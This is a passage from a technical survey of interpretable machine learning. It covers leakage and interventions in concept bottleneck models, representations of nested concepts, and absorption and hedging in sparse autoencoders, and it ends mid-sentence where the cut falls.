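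Sinha and Zhang also describe a test in which Raman and colleagues covered the part of a picture that showed a concept, and models still predicted it. This can be reasonable, because the rest of a bird is good evidence for the colour of a hidden wing. But someone reading the model's score for wing colour would probably assume that the wing was visible.

In some recent models, the choice of concepts hardly affects accuracy. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that if the encoder's last step is a matrix $W_c$ and the label predictor is a matrix $W_f$, the two combine into a single matrix $W = W_fW_c$. With enough concepts, the model can do whatever an ordinary linear classifier can. Such models were over 85% accurate on 100 ImageNet classes even when the "concepts" were random strings of letters or terms from Roman law. High accuracy is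 therefore not evidence that a model uses its concepts. Tapli and colleagues recommend adding a nonlinear layer to the encoder and testing every model with irrelevant concepts.

### How much leaks, and a stricter bottleneck

Skirzyński and colleagues measured leakage with pictures of fictional robots, whose type depends on their body parts according to a known rule. The training pictures showed only six of the ten kinds of foot, and the concepts were the 12 that annotators would list after seeing those pictures. They tested four model designs. The standard model represents each concept as one score, the embedding model as a list of numbers, and the probabilistic model as a Gaussian distribution. The energy-based model trains concept detection and label prediction together.

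They also tested corrections that used either the true labels or the model's own answers rounded to yes or no. The last two columns show the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the robots they corrected.

| | Leakage from the task | Leakage between concepts | Model's own answers | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.052 | 0.012 | 0.0 | +27.7 |
| Embedding | 0.098 | 0.024 | −18.0 | +9.3 |
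| Probabilistic | 0.108 | 0.041 | −17.7 | −6.7 |
| Energy-based | 0.002 | 0.000 | −6.0 | +3.5 |

Giving the embedding and probabilistic models their own answers changed no concept but lowered their performance by about 18 points, presumably because it erased leaked information, as in the "bird" example. The energy-based model has almost no measured leakage because, until someone corrects it, it predicts the robot's type from the picture instead of from the concepts. Its low leakage score therefore doesn't mean it uses the concepts properly. The leakage figures come from a single training run, so small differences between them mean little.

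*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces leakage to the training objective, which rewards a latent for predicting its concept but doesn't penalise it for encoding anything else. A latent that encoded the entire image would therefore satisfy the objective.

Their remedy, the minimal concept bottleneck model, adds a penalty for the distance between each latent and a target that depends only on the concept's label. For a yes-or-no concept, the target is 3 for "yes" and −3 for "no". A latent that always matches its target takes only these two values, so it carries no information beyond the label. This enforces purity without requiring independence, so the latents for "bird" and "flies" can remain correlated. For a graded concept, the target is three times the concept's value, so a vote share of 0.67 would have a target of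 about 2.

To test the remedy, they left some factors or attributes out of the concept set and measured how much the latents revealed about the omitted ones beyond what the concept labels did. The table gives this extra information as a percentage of the initial uncertainty, followed by task accuracy. MPI3D consists of pictures of a robot arm, CIFAR-10 of small photographs, and CUB of bird photographs.

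| | MPI3D | CIFAR-10 | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 35.0%, accuracy 100% | 19.8%, accuracy 72.1% | 3.8%, accuracy 77.4% |
| Standard bottleneck | 28.1%, accuracy 99.9% | 18.5%, accuracy 73.8% | 3.8%, accuracy 77.6% |
| Embedding bottleneck | 43.2%, accuracy 100% | 27.2%, accuracy 73.1% | 3.9%, accuracy 77.5% |
| Minimal bottleneck, strongest penalty | 0.0%, accuracy 24.9% | 17.6%, accuracy 70.5% | 2.4%, accuracy 73.5% |

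The standard bottleneck does little better than an ordinary network, which supports the claim in the paper's title. The penalty removes all the measured leakage on MPI3D, where the task depends almost entirely on information outside the concepts, but very little on CIFAR-10. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that complete removal is difficult for highly varied data.

### The dispute over leakage

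Drops like the one from 99.9% to 24.9% led Espinosa Zarlenga to defend leakage. Most concept sets are incomplete, meaning that the picture contains information about the task that the concepts leave out, or $I(Y;X|C) > 0$. Without the concept "scales", for example, a model may be unable to recognise reptiles. A strict bottleneck has to give up that information, and few people would use a model that is much less accurate as a result.

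Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. *Sufficiency* requires the latents to keep the information about the task that the concepts leave out. *Localisation* requires each concept's own contribution to the task to lie in the part of the latent that a correction overwrites. To encourage both, the training loss also penalises mistakes the model makes when every concept has its true value.

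The main test used 22 concepts from the bird photographs. A model with 500 extra, unnamed latents identified the species with 73.3% accuracy, compared with 47.6% for a strict bottleneck. It detected the concepts almost as well, scoring 93.7% against 93.9% on a measure where chance is 50%. Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five latents with the largest weights for each species in the two models. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, close to the 4.5 shared by two training runs of the strict model. Without the added loss, only 2.0 were the same. Espinosa Zarlenga suggests that if the strict model is interpretable, the model with extra latents should be considered interpretable too.

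Critics answer that a person can no longer work out the model's reasoning from the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that with an incomplete concept set, a strict model cannot fully explain its predictions either. The reply is partly right, because the concepts cannot determine the correct answer in either model. But in the strict model they do determine the model's own answer, including its mistakes. They don't in the model with 500 unnamed latents, and similar weights for the named latents don't show how much the unnamed ones contribute to a particular prediction.

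The test also supports a narrower conclusion than the title suggests. The extra information has its own latents, so the test doesn't show that a latent named "bird" can safely encode the colour of the sky. Almudévar and colleagues propose adding a latent for whatever the concepts leave out, so both sides could accept pure named latents alongside some unnamed ones.

The robot experiment gives some support to each side. Before any corrections, the embedding model was 85.8% accurate and the standard model 77.6%, so the extra information helped. After corrections to every concept, the embedding model reached 87.6% and the standard model 85.7%, and neither exceeded the 88% of a network without concepts. The standard model reached 92.0% when it had the right concepts.

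In October 2026, Espinosa Zarlenga and four others showed that the two conditions for benign leakage are not enough. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) proves that correcting a concept can increase the average error by any amount, even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes. The conditions describe what information the latents contain, but not how the label predictor responds when one latent changes and the others stay the same. Suppose the encoder often fails to identify ostriches as birds, and training has adjusted the unnamed latents to compensate. When a person corrects "bird" to "yes", the label predictor counts the same fact twice.

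The added loss considers only the case where someone corrects every concept, but people usually correct a few. Verghese and colleagues trained models on 80 different sets of 50 bird concepts and corrected the concepts one at a time, in 512 random orders. With the added loss, correcting all 50 concepts helped slightly on average. But in 91.2% of the orders, there was some point at which the model did worse than with no corrections. They then added a penalty for every increase in loss after a single correction,

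$$\max\big(0,\; \ell_{S\cup\{i\}} - \ell_S\big),$$

where $\ell_S$ is the loss after correcting the concepts in $S$. This reduced the share to 51.4%, with almost no effect on accuracy.

They count any increase in average loss above the starting point as harm, and most increases were small. With the June loss alone, the worst point in an order was on average 0.0054 above the start, compared with a rise of 0.0198 after correcting everything in a model trained without that loss. The 91.2% therefore measures how common harm is, not how severe. Verghese and colleagues add that a complete concept set would not rule out harm, because correcting one concept but not those that depend on it can produce a combination the label predictor has never seen.

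### Setting "bird" to yes

Suppose a model sees a blurred photograph and is almost certain that it shows a vehicle. It has no other evidence, so it gives "flies" a score of 0.10 and "large" a score of 0.90, the rates for vehicles in the 1,000 pictures. A person recognises a bird and sets "bird" to yes. The other concepts could respond in three ways:

| | animal | dog | flies | large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
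| Leave everything else as predicted | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Move everything to its rate among birds | 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Change only what the meaning of "bird" demands | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

When one concept is changed, a standard concept bottleneck model leaves the others as predicted. This creates the impossible state "bird but not animal", for which no training picture shows the right answer. Suppose the task is to predict whether a picture shows something alive. One label predictor might use the score for "animal", while another adds the scores for "bird" and "dog". They agree on all 1,000 pictures, but in this state the first predicts no and the second predicts yes. Changing "animal" to yes makes them agree again.

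Whether "flies" should change depends on what the person is trying to do. Someone who corrects a misreading gives the model new evidence, so "flies" should move to the probability of flight given both "bird" and the picture. For the blurred photograph, that is the rate among all birds, 0.90. A clear photograph can provide more evidence, which resetting "flies" to 0.90 would ignore. If it shows that the bird is large, "flies" should move to the rate for large birds, 0.50. If it instead shows stubby wings, which are 20 times as common among flightless birds as among those that fly, the odds of flight fall from 9:1 to 9:20, a probability of 0.31.

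Someone else may want to know what would happen if the vehicle were replaced with a bird. Being a bird is one of the causes of flying, so "flies" should again change. Correcting a label and changing the world have different effects when the person edits "flies" instead. Correcting "flies" to "yes" gives strong evidence for "bird", since 360 of the 380 things that fly are birds. But changing whether something can fly, for example by clipping a bird's wings, should leave "bird" unchanged.

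A third person may want to draw a bird that is otherwise as much like the vehicle as possible, even if the bird is unusually large and cannot fly. This is separate control, which means changing only what the meaning of "bird" requires.

The meanings of two concepts don't always determine how correcting one should change the other. If "bird" is set to yes, "animal" must also be yes, but if "bird" is set to no, "animal" could be either, because the picture could show a dog or a lorry. Among the pictures that don't show a bird, two thirds show an animal. Any method that passes corrections from one concept to another therefore has to treat a change to yes differently from a change to no.

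### Bottlenecks that pass a correction on

An *autoregressive* bottleneck, which Havasi and colleagues proposed in 2022, predicts the concepts in a fixed order, each from the picture and the concepts before it:

$$p(c_1,\dots,c_k|x) = \prod_{i=1}^k p(c_i\,|\,x, c_1,\dots,c_{i-1}).$$

The order in which a model predicts concepts affects what a correction changes. If it predicts "bird" before "flies", correcting "bird" changes the prediction for "flies", which still depends on the image too. Correcting "flies" has no effect on "bird" unless the model also infers earlier concepts from later ones.

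Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, found that such a model took 14 times as long to train on the bird photographs as a standard one. The model predicted the concepts better (94.2% against 80.9%) but the species worse (67.0% against 73.8%). Almudévar and colleagues found almost no difference in concept accuracy on the same data set (96.2% against 96.3%). The two studies' results may differ because each group trained its standard model differently.

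A *stochastic* bottleneck treats the concepts' logits as draws from a joint normal distribution with means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$. Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe how a correction works. A person sets the logits of the concepts in $S$ to new values $\eta'_S$, and the means of the rest move to

$$\bar\mu = \mu_{\text{rest}} + \Sigma_{\text{rest},S}\,\Sigma_{S,S}^{-1}\,(\eta'_S - \mu_S).$$

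Suppose the logits for "bird" and "flies" both have a mean of −1 (a probability of 0.27) and a variance of 4, with a covariance of 3. If a person answers "yes" to "bird" and this sets its logit to 3 (a probability of 0.95), the mean for "flies" becomes $-1 + \tfrac34(3+1) = 2$ (a probability of 0.88). If "yes" is set to a probability of 0.99 instead, the probability for "flies" rises to 0.96. The same answer therefore changes "flies" by different amounts, depending on the number used for "yes".

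The normal distribution also fits nested concepts poorly. Its adjustments are symmetric, so if setting "bird" to yes raises "animal", setting "bird" to no lowers "animal" by the same rule. And because it gives every combination some probability, "bird but not animal" becomes unlikely but not impossible.

Hoffmann and colleagues added a covariance matrix to a finished bottleneck model of the bird photographs without retraining the rest. This took 740 seconds, compared with 8,134 for training a stochastic model from scratch. They measured how accurately the model identified species as a person corrected more and more concepts, and summarised the results as the area under the accuracy curve, which is at most 1. The area rose from 0.955 for the standard model to 0.968, and to 0.970 when training included random corrections. The gains would probably be smaller on other data, because every picture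 of a species has the same concept labels in this version of the data set, so a person who corrects one concept gives the model a lot of information about the others. Kalampalikis and colleagues found that some corrections made both the standard and the stochastic model worse.

Almudévar and colleagues found that latents in autoregressive and stochastic models leak about as much as in standard ones (28.2% and 24.3% on MPI3D, against 28.1%). But the label predictors in these models receive only yes-or-no values drawn from the scores, so little of the leaked information affects the predicted label. Corrections are therefore more reliable, but accuracy on MPI3D falls to 24.2%.

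*Causal-graph* bottlenecks use arrows between concepts, such as one from "bird" to "flies". A change passes along the arrows but not against them. This is right for changes to the world but wrong for correcting a prediction, since evidence about "flies" should also affect "bird". Someone must also supply the graph or learn it from data. For celebrity faces, Kalampalikis and colleagues use a graph with an arrow from "high cheekbones" to "narrow eyes". Such an arrow is hard to interpret, because annotators' agreement on high cheekbones was essentially random in the study by Wu, Bezold and colleagues.

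Kalampalikis and colleagues propose a more flexible model, CREAM, whose concept graph can include arrows, two-way correlations and groups of mutually exclusive concepts. Each concept has its own hidden inputs, and the network keeps only the connections the graph permits. To pass on a correction, CREAM calculates which hidden input would have produced the corrected value, then recomputes the dependent concepts. For example, in a set of clothing pictures, changing "clothes" can change "tops". CREAM can pass on corrections this way only if the steps from hidden inputs to concepts are reversible.

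The graph also specifies which concepts each answer may use, and this restriction is what prevented leakage. The clothing pictures had eight concepts, and perfect labels for them allow only 60% accuracy on the task. A standard bottleneck reached 91.2%, so at least 31 points came from leakage. CREAM with links between concepts, but no limits on which concepts each answer could use, reached 90.3%. Making some concepts mutually exclusive reduced this to 67.6%, and limiting each answer to its own concepts reduced it to about 57%. CREAM can recover the lost accuracy through a separate unnamed channel, but the effect of such a channel on interpretability is disputed.

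*Logical rules* can enforce meaning directly. A model can give probability zero to every forbidden combination, such as "bird but not animal", and rescale the rest. When a person sets "bird" to yes, the model keeps only the combinations that include a bird. With the 16 allowed combinations of "animal", "bird", "dog", "flies" and "large", it can list them all and calculate exactly the probability of flight given the bird and the picture. With 40 concepts there are too many combinations to list, so larger models need rules with a simpler structure. In CREAM, the scores of mutually exclusive concepts add up to 1, so setting "bird" to 1 sets "dog" to 0.

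| | Setting "bird" to yes also changes | Setting "flies" to yes also changes | What happens to "one latent, one concept" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | nothing | nothing | kept, but impossible combinations can occur |
| Autoregressive, "bird" before "flies" | "flies" | only later concepts | later concepts depend on earlier ones |
| Stochastic | every correlated concept | every correlated concept | each pair of concepts also has a covariance (6,216 of them for 112 concepts) |
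| Causal graph, "bird" to "flies" | "flies" | not "bird" | each concept also depends on its causes |
| Logical rules alone | "animal" and "dog" | nothing | mutually exclusive concepts share a block |

Automatically updating related concepts when a person corrects one saves that person work, but it makes the scores harder to interpret. A score of 0.90 for "flies" may mean that the model detected long wings, or only that someone said the picture shows a bird. A model could show two scores, one based on the picture alone and one that also uses the other concepts.

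Passing a correction on to dependent concepts also spreads mistakes. Skirzyński and colleagues compared a simulated expert with a language model that corrected concepts by looking at the robots. Both were right about 80% of the time. But across the correct concept set and the annotators' set combined, the expert achieved 42% of the gain from perfect corrections and the language model only 11%. With the correct set alone, the language model's corrections slightly lowered accuracy. Its mistakes were concentrated on whether the robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. The models in that experiment don't pass corrections on. In a model that does, a wrong answer about knees would also change every concept that depends on them. The same would happen if a person had to answer yes or no about a borderline case of "large" and the model treated the answer as certain.

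## Representing concepts that contain other concepts

Correcting "bird" to yes means "animal" must also be yes, whatever the training method. A designer can still arrange the latents to encode this link, so that impossible combinations, such as a bird that is not an animal, never occur. The right arrangement depends on how the concepts are nested.

### Three kinds of nesting

A *subtype* is a concept whose every instance also falls under a wider concept, as every dog is an animal.

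A *conditional property* exists only for some types of thing. For example, a moon has a phase, but a spaceship does not. If 0 stands for a new moon, recording the spaceship's phase as 0 would wrongly treat a missing property as a low value.

A *coarse factor* limits the values of finer ones, as the overall colour of a mosaic limits the colours of its tiles. Every picture of a mosaic has values for both, but they depend strongly on each other. The coarse factor may even be redundant, since the colours of the tiles determine the overall colour.

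One concept set can contain all of these relations. For example, "bird" is a subtype of "animal", only winged things have a wing colour, and a bird's overall colour governs the colours of its parts.

### Latents that switch on and off

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Benchmarks, Algorithms, and Metrics for Hierarchical Disentanglement*, proposed latents that are active only when a parent concept has a particular value. They compared this to a settings window in which some sliders appear only when a particular radio button is selected. Each picture corresponds to a path down a tree of choices, and only the latents along that path are active.

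Spaceshapes, one of the two kinds of test data, consists of black-and-white pictures of a moon, a star or a spaceship. Every shape has a horizontal and a vertical position. Moons also have a phase, stars have a sharpness of shine, and ships have an angle. Some ships have a jet, and only those have a jet length. A picture of a moon therefore has three continuous factors, while a picture of a ship with a jet has four.

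Each example in Chopsticks is a series of 64 numbers that starts as a straight line with a random slope, height, or both. A coin flip determines whether to cut the line and shift or tilt its right half, and this process can repeat up to a maximum depth. Each cut adds factors that uncut lines lack. The eight versions of Chopsticks differ in maximum depth and in which factors vary.

Their first algorithm, MIMOSA, finds the tree without labels:

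1. Train an ordinary autoencoder to compress each input to a short list of numbers.
2. Around each point in the compressed space, find the directions in which its neighbours spread out. Moons spread out in three directions, and ships with jets in four.
3. Join neighbouring points into groups if their directions agree. Then join similar groups over longer distances and discard small leftovers.
4. Link each group to the higher-dimensional group that best encloses it. For example, a ship without a jet resembles a ship with a very short one, so the two groups lie close together.

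The second algorithm, COFHAE, trains an autoencoder that follows this tree:

1. The encoder computes a choice at every branch and a provisional value for every latent.
2. It sets the latents off the chosen path to zero, and the decoder reconstructs the input from the rest.
3. Training penalises reconstruction errors and any choices that differ from MIMOSA's.
4. Training also shuffles each latent's values among the inputs for which that latent is active, and penalises the encoder if a discriminator can detect the difference.

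The shuffling resembles Funke and colleagues' method, but assumes that the continuous factors are independent within each type. Ross and Doshi-Velez call this a major assumption. It would not hold for real birds, because large birds tend to have long wings.

MIMOSA recovered the correct tree for eight of the nine data sets. For the hardest version of Chopsticks, it generally found 12 of the 14 nodes and discarded about a quarter of the data as leftovers. To score the autoencoders, Ross and Doshi-Velez matched each true factor with a latent and measured how well each predicted the other wherever both were active. COFHAE had the highest scores on all nine data sets, and its scores were nearly perfect on six. On Spaceshapes, one COFHAE model scored 0.89 out of 1, while a model trained with an earlier method that makes all latents independent scored 0.69.

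All parts of the method seem necessary. In a test on one version of Chopsticks, giving the autoencoder the correct tree and path for every input helped but did not fully separate the factors. Shuffling latents across all inputs brought no further improvement, but shuffling them only where they were active brought the score close to that of a model trained on the true factors.

Switching latents off can also make descriptions shorter. Suppose seven eighths of the inputs need one number to describe them and the rest need eight, at 32 bits per number. A fixed list needs $8 \times 32 = 256$ bits for every input. A tree needs

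$$\tfrac18(8\times 32) + \tfrac78(1 \times 32) + 1 = 61$$

bits on average, where the extra bit records which kind of input it is. Ross and Doshi-Velez suggest that trees might therefore emerge from training that rewards short descriptions. They mention patients with different subtypes of diabetes as a possible application, but their own tests used artificial data, almost all of it free of noise.

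### Merging up and pushing down

Even a correct tree does not determine the number of latents. Phase, shine and angle are never active together, so a single latent could represent whichever one applies. Ross and Doshi-Velez call this *merging up*. Conversely, horizontal and vertical position could each have separate latents for moons, stars and ships, which they call *pushing down*.

| Arrangement of Spaceshapes | Continuous latents | Number |
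|---|---|---|
| As described above | two for position, then phase, shine, angle and jet length | 6 |
| Merged up | two for position, one for phase, shine or angle, and jet length | 4 |
| Pushed down | two for position for each of three shapes, then phase, shine, angle and jet length | 10 |

Giving ships with and without jets their own latents for position and angle would increase the number of latents to 13. All these versions can draw the same pictures, and each uses three or four latents per picture. A person moving the sliders would hardly notice a difference, except that some labels would change with the shape. Ross and Doshi-Velez therefore leave open which arrangement is most natural and count all of them as equally good in their main score.

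For someone who wants one latent per human concept, the original six latents fit best. People think of a moon's position and a ship's position as the same property, but a moon's phase and a ship's angle as different properties. The merged latent stands for three concepts, and a person cannot interpret its value without knowing the shape. After pushing down, one concept, horizontal position, has three latents.

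Less artificial concepts leave more room for disagreement. For example, a latent for "large for its kind" is merged up and a latent for length in centimetres is not, but users may want either.

### Coarse factors that govern finer ones

*Boxhead* (Chen, Dittadi and colleagues, 2021) presents a data set in which a cube stands in a simple room. A square on the cube is divided into four smaller squares. The large square's overall hue limits the hues of its four parts, and the strength of this dependence differs across three versions of the data. The other factors are the hues of the wall, floor and cube, the cube's size and the viewing angle.

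The experiment used 480 VAEs of four types, each with 12 latents. Two types had a single layer of latents. The other two had three layers of four, added one at a time during training so that the first layer could learn the factors with the largest effect on the picture. The three-layer models generally separated both the large-scale and the fine factors better. A single layer has limited capacity, and it tends to encode the colours of whole walls at the expense of the four small hues.

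Stronger dependence made the fine hues harder to separate, although it made the pictures easier for the models to fit. Layers therefore reduced the problem of correlated factors but did not remove it. For their score, Chen and colleagues list the wall, floor and cube hues, the angle and the size as large-scale factors, but they do not list the square's overall hue. The result is therefore better evidence that layers help with small details than that they separate a coarse factor from the finer ones it governs.

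Kong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Discrete Concepts in Latent Hierarchical Models*, asked when unlabelled data are enough to determine a hierarchy of concepts that each take a limited number of values. In one of their examples, a dog's eyes and fur are correlated because both depend on its breed. Their method first identifies low-level concepts, such as the type of eyes, and then uses the dependences among them to find higher-level ones, such as breed.

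Identifying the low-level concepts requires, among other things, that:

- each picture determines the values of all its latents;
- the discrete concepts have factorised support;
- no two latents have exactly the same direct links in the hierarchy;
- no low-level concept affects only parts of the picture that another one also affects.

To see how the higher levels come out, suppose that breed fully explains the dependence between eyes and fur. Then

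$$P(\text{eyes}, \text{fur}) = \sum_k P(\text{breed } k)\,P(\text{eyes}\,|\,k)\,P(\text{fur}\,|\,k).$$

Each term is a table in which eyes and fur are independent. With three types of eyes, three types of fur and two breeds, two such tables are typically enough to produce the full 3×3 table, whereas an arbitrary 3×3 table might need three. We can therefore find the number of breeds from the smallest number of tables that works, without any breed labels. Kong and colleagues compare these numbers for many groups of concepts and use them to reconstruct the hierarchy. The theory also places other conditions on the hierarchy's shape, and some arrows may remain ambiguous.

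On nine artificial hierarchies, the method recovered the true links with F1 scores between 0.93 and 0.98, where 1 is perfect. An earlier method that cannot represent the higher-level concepts scored between 0.63 and 0.69. Kong and colleagues also looked for a hierarchy in an image generator that turns noise into a picture step by step. Adding "dog" to the prompt worked only at the first step, while adding "wide eyes" still worked five steps later, so they conclude that "dog" is the higher-level concept. They acknowledge that their theory gives no guarantees for such generators.

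This theory suits coarse factors, but not separate yes-or-no variables for "dog" and "animal". Their support is not factorised, because nothing can be a dog without being an animal. Combining them into a single variable, "kind", removes that obstacle.

### Nested categories in language models

Large language models learn from text without anyone assigning latents to concepts, and researchers have looked for nesting in the vectors they compute. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, studied a model's last step, which chooses the next word. The model has a vector $\lambda(x)$ for the text so far and a vector $\gamma(y)$ for each possible next word, and it calculates

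$$P(y\,|\,x) = \frac{e^{\lambda(x)\cdot\gamma(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{\lambda(x)\cdot\gamma(y')}}.$$

They first whiten the word vectors, as concept whitening does with a network's channels. In the transformed space, they look for a vector $\ell_{\text{animal}}$ that has the same positive dot product with every animal word and a dot product of zero with all other words. Adding this vector to the text's vector makes animal words more likely, but does not change the odds of "dog" against "eagle".

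If "animal" and "bird" both have such vectors, suitably scaled, then

$$\ell_{\text{animal}} \cdot (\ell_{\text{bird}} - \ell_{\text{animal}}) = 0.$$

The vector for "bird" is the vector for "animal" plus a perpendicular part for what distinguishes birds from other animals. For example, "animal" could be (1, 0, 0), "bird" (1, 1, 0) and "dog" (1, 0, 1). The vectors for "bird" and "dog" overlap because both include the vector for "animal". Park and colleagues suggest that tools for interpreting models should separate "animal" from what each subtype adds, since those parts are perpendicular.

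They tested this on the language model Gemma-2B with 593 noun categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. They estimated each category's vector from 70% of its words. On average, the remaining words' dot products with that vector matched the prediction, while those of random words were close to zero. When they shuffled the word vectors so that a category's words were no longer related, the remaining words' dot products no longer matched the prediction.

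Adding the vector that points from "plant" to "animal" increased the log odds of animal words against plant words by 5.1 on average. It changed the log odds of reptile words against mammal words by only −0.06 on average, but the standard deviation was 1.2, so individual pairs such as "snake" and "dog" could still shift noticeably.

The perpendicular relation also held in the data, but *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that it would hold for almost anything. The paper found the same pattern for emotions (joy was perpendicular to sadness, not opposite to it), for categories of randomly chosen objects, and for word vectors from an untrained model. If a model has at least as many dimensions as words, whitening can make all the word vectors perpendicular, and any invented hierarchy then satisfies the equation. Gemma-2B has far more words than its 2,048 dimensions,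 but random vectors in that many dimensions are still nearly perpendicular, with typical cosines of about $1/\sqrt{2048} \approx 0.02$.

One of Park and colleagues' controls answers part of this criticism. With shuffled vectors, the perpendicular relation still appeared as long as every word used to estimate "bird" was also used to estimate "animal". When they estimated each category from its own random 70% of words, the relation held for the real vectors but not for the shuffled ones, whose cosines were around −0.2. So real categories differ from arbitrary ones. However, the equation is mostly another way of writing that bird words score as highly on "animal" as other animal words do. The held-out words already showed this more directly, and seem to be better evidence that the model represents these categories.

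The method also covers only the model's last layer and concepts that a single word in its vocabulary can express. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) extends the search to earlier layers and to longer names, such as Babe Ruth, treated as a subtype of baseball player. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) traces the geometry to how often words appear together. If that is right, the model's vectors may reflect how people write about birds and animals more than what the words mean.

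### Why sparse autoencoders absorb general concepts

Park and colleagues started with known categories. A *sparse autoencoder* instead tries to discover a language model's concepts without labels. It takes the vector $a$ that the model computes at some layer and describes it with thousands of latents $f_i$, most of which are zero for any given input. Each latent has a direction $d_i$, and the reconstruction $\hat a$ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its latent's value, plus a constant. In one common version, training minimises

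$$\|a - \hat a\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i.$$

The second term favours descriptions that use few latents. Other versions directly limit how many can be active. Researchers hope that each latent will then match one concept that a person can recognise.

For subtypes, few active latents and one latent per concept are conflicting goals. Suppose a network represents every picture of a bird in the 1,000-picture collection as an "animal" direction plus a "bird" direction, and every picture of a dog as "animal" plus "dog". The three directions are perpendicular, and vehicles have none of them. An autoencoder with three latents could reconstruct all this perfectly in two ways:

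| | "animal" latent | "bird" latent | "dog" latent | Total activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One latent per concept | active for 800 pictures | active for 400 | active for 400 | 1,600 |
| "Animal" absorbed into its subtypes | never active | active for 400, adds "animal" and "bird" | active for 400, adds "animal" and "dog" | 800 |

Absorbing "animal" halves the number of activations without reducing accuracy. If the penalty depends on the latents' values and each direction has length 1, the penalty falls by less, from 1,600 to about 1,131, because the combined directions need larger values, but training still favours absorption.

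If the collection also had 100 pictures of cats but the autoencoder had no latent for "cat", the "animal" latent would respond only to the cats. It would be right whenever it responded, but it would miss 800 of the 900 animals. The absorbing "bird" latent is not wrong, since it has the direction that Park and colleagues' theory assigns to "bird".

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) showed this in an artificial test with four features, each with its own direction. When the features occurred independently, an autoencoder with four latents recovered them perfectly. They then made one feature occur only when a more common one did. The common feature's latent stopped responding whenever the rarer feature was present, and the rarer feature's latent also represented the common feature's direction. They proved that this change in the latents lowers the training loss.

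Absorption differs from *feature splitting*, in which a larger autoencoder replaces a broad latent with several narrower ones, such as "algebra" and "geometry" in place of "mathematics". Splitting is fairly harmless, because a person can find the narrower latents and combine them. Absorption is harder to notice, because the broad latent still seems to represent the whole concept but has arbitrary exceptions.

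The first letters of words provide a test for absorption in real models, because the correct answer is always known. In one autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B, a latent seemed to represent "starts with S" but did not respond to "short". A different latent did, and its direction contained a small amount of "starts with S". This latent was about five times as active as the usual "starts with S" latent, so it contributed a similar amount of that information. Removing the "short" latent strongly affected the model's ability to name the word's first letter, but it no longer had much effect once the "starts with S" part was removed from its direction.

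Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had released. It was more common in larger autoencoders and in those with fewer active latents. Their count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the usual latents are completely inactive and one other latent clearly takes over. They point out that absorption matters most when someone relies on a latent to detect every case of something, such as bias or deception.

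For a similar reason, a large autoencoder with spare latents could learn misleading latents even for concepts that are correlated but not nested. Separate latents for "bird" and "flies" need $400 + 380 = 780$ activations. Adding a third latent for "bird that flies" reduces this to 420, one for each picture that shows a bird or something that flies. The latent for "bird" would then respond only to the 40 flightless birds.

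### Too few latents, and the Matryoshka remedy

A smaller autoencoder has less room for absorbing latents, but *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that if it has too few latents for all the features, a latent mixes in parts of related features that have no latent of their own. This is called *hedging*.

Consider only the "animal" and "bird" directions, with 400 pictures of birds, 400 of other animals and one latent. If the latent represents "animal" exactly, it leaves out the "bird" part of the 400 bird pictures, so the total squared error is 400. The best single direction is 0.85 "animal" plus 0.53 "bird", which reduces the error to 153. The latent then responds to every animal, but more strongly to birds.

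The reconstruction error causes hedging, so a stronger sparsity penalty does not prevent it when features are nested. The penalty can prevent it when features have a weak positive correlation and also occur separately. If two features tend to exclude each other, the latent for one includes a negative amount of the other. In these artificial tests, the latents represented features that were correlated but not nested correctly when there were enough latents for every feature.

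Chanin and colleagues measured hedging in language models by adding 64 latents to a trained autoencoder and continuing to train it. If the old latents contained parts of the features that the new latents came to represent, the extra training should remove those parts. They compared how much the old latents moved along the new latents' directions with how much they moved along random ones. Among autoencoders with 128 to 65,536 latents, hedging was much worse in the small ones, especially those with 4,096 or fewer, but even the largest showed some.

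*Matryoshka* autoencoders, which take their name from nested Russian dolls, are a proposed remedy for absorption. They require the first few latents to reconstruct the input on their own, then a larger group that includes them, and so on. For group sizes $m_1 < m_2 < \dots$, the loss is

$$\sum_m \big(\|a - \hat a_m\|^2 + \lambda S_m\big),$$

where $\hat a_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents and $S_m$ is their sparsity penalty. An "animal" latent in the smallest group cannot leave its work to a "bird" latent in a larger one.

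In the example with "animal", "bird" and "dog" directions, suppose the smallest group has one latent. Its reconstruction error depends on what it represents:

| The first latent | Squared error over the 1,000 pictures |
|---|---|
| "animal", but never active because its subtypes have absorbed it | 1,600 |
| "bird" with "animal" absorbed, active for birds only | 800 |
| "animal" exactly, active for every animal | 800 |
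| the average of a bird and a dog, active for every animal | 400 |

The last option does best. The other two latents can then represent the difference between birds and dogs, so the full reconstruction is still perfect. The first latent no longer has exceptions, but it mixes in half of "bird" and half of "dog". It works well for telling whether a picture shows an animal, but using it to add "animal" to a picture also adds features of particular animals.

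Chanin and colleagues also conclude that, in general, Matryoshka autoencoders reduce absorption but increase hedging, because their smallest groups are in effect very small autoencoders. Giving the groups different weights in the loss can improve the balance, though both problems remain. Good weights are hard to choose without knowing the true features, which the autoencoder is meant to find.

### Choosing a representation for nested concepts

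Someone who already has a list of named concepts can avoid many of these problems by building the nesting into the model or by training with labels. There are three main options:

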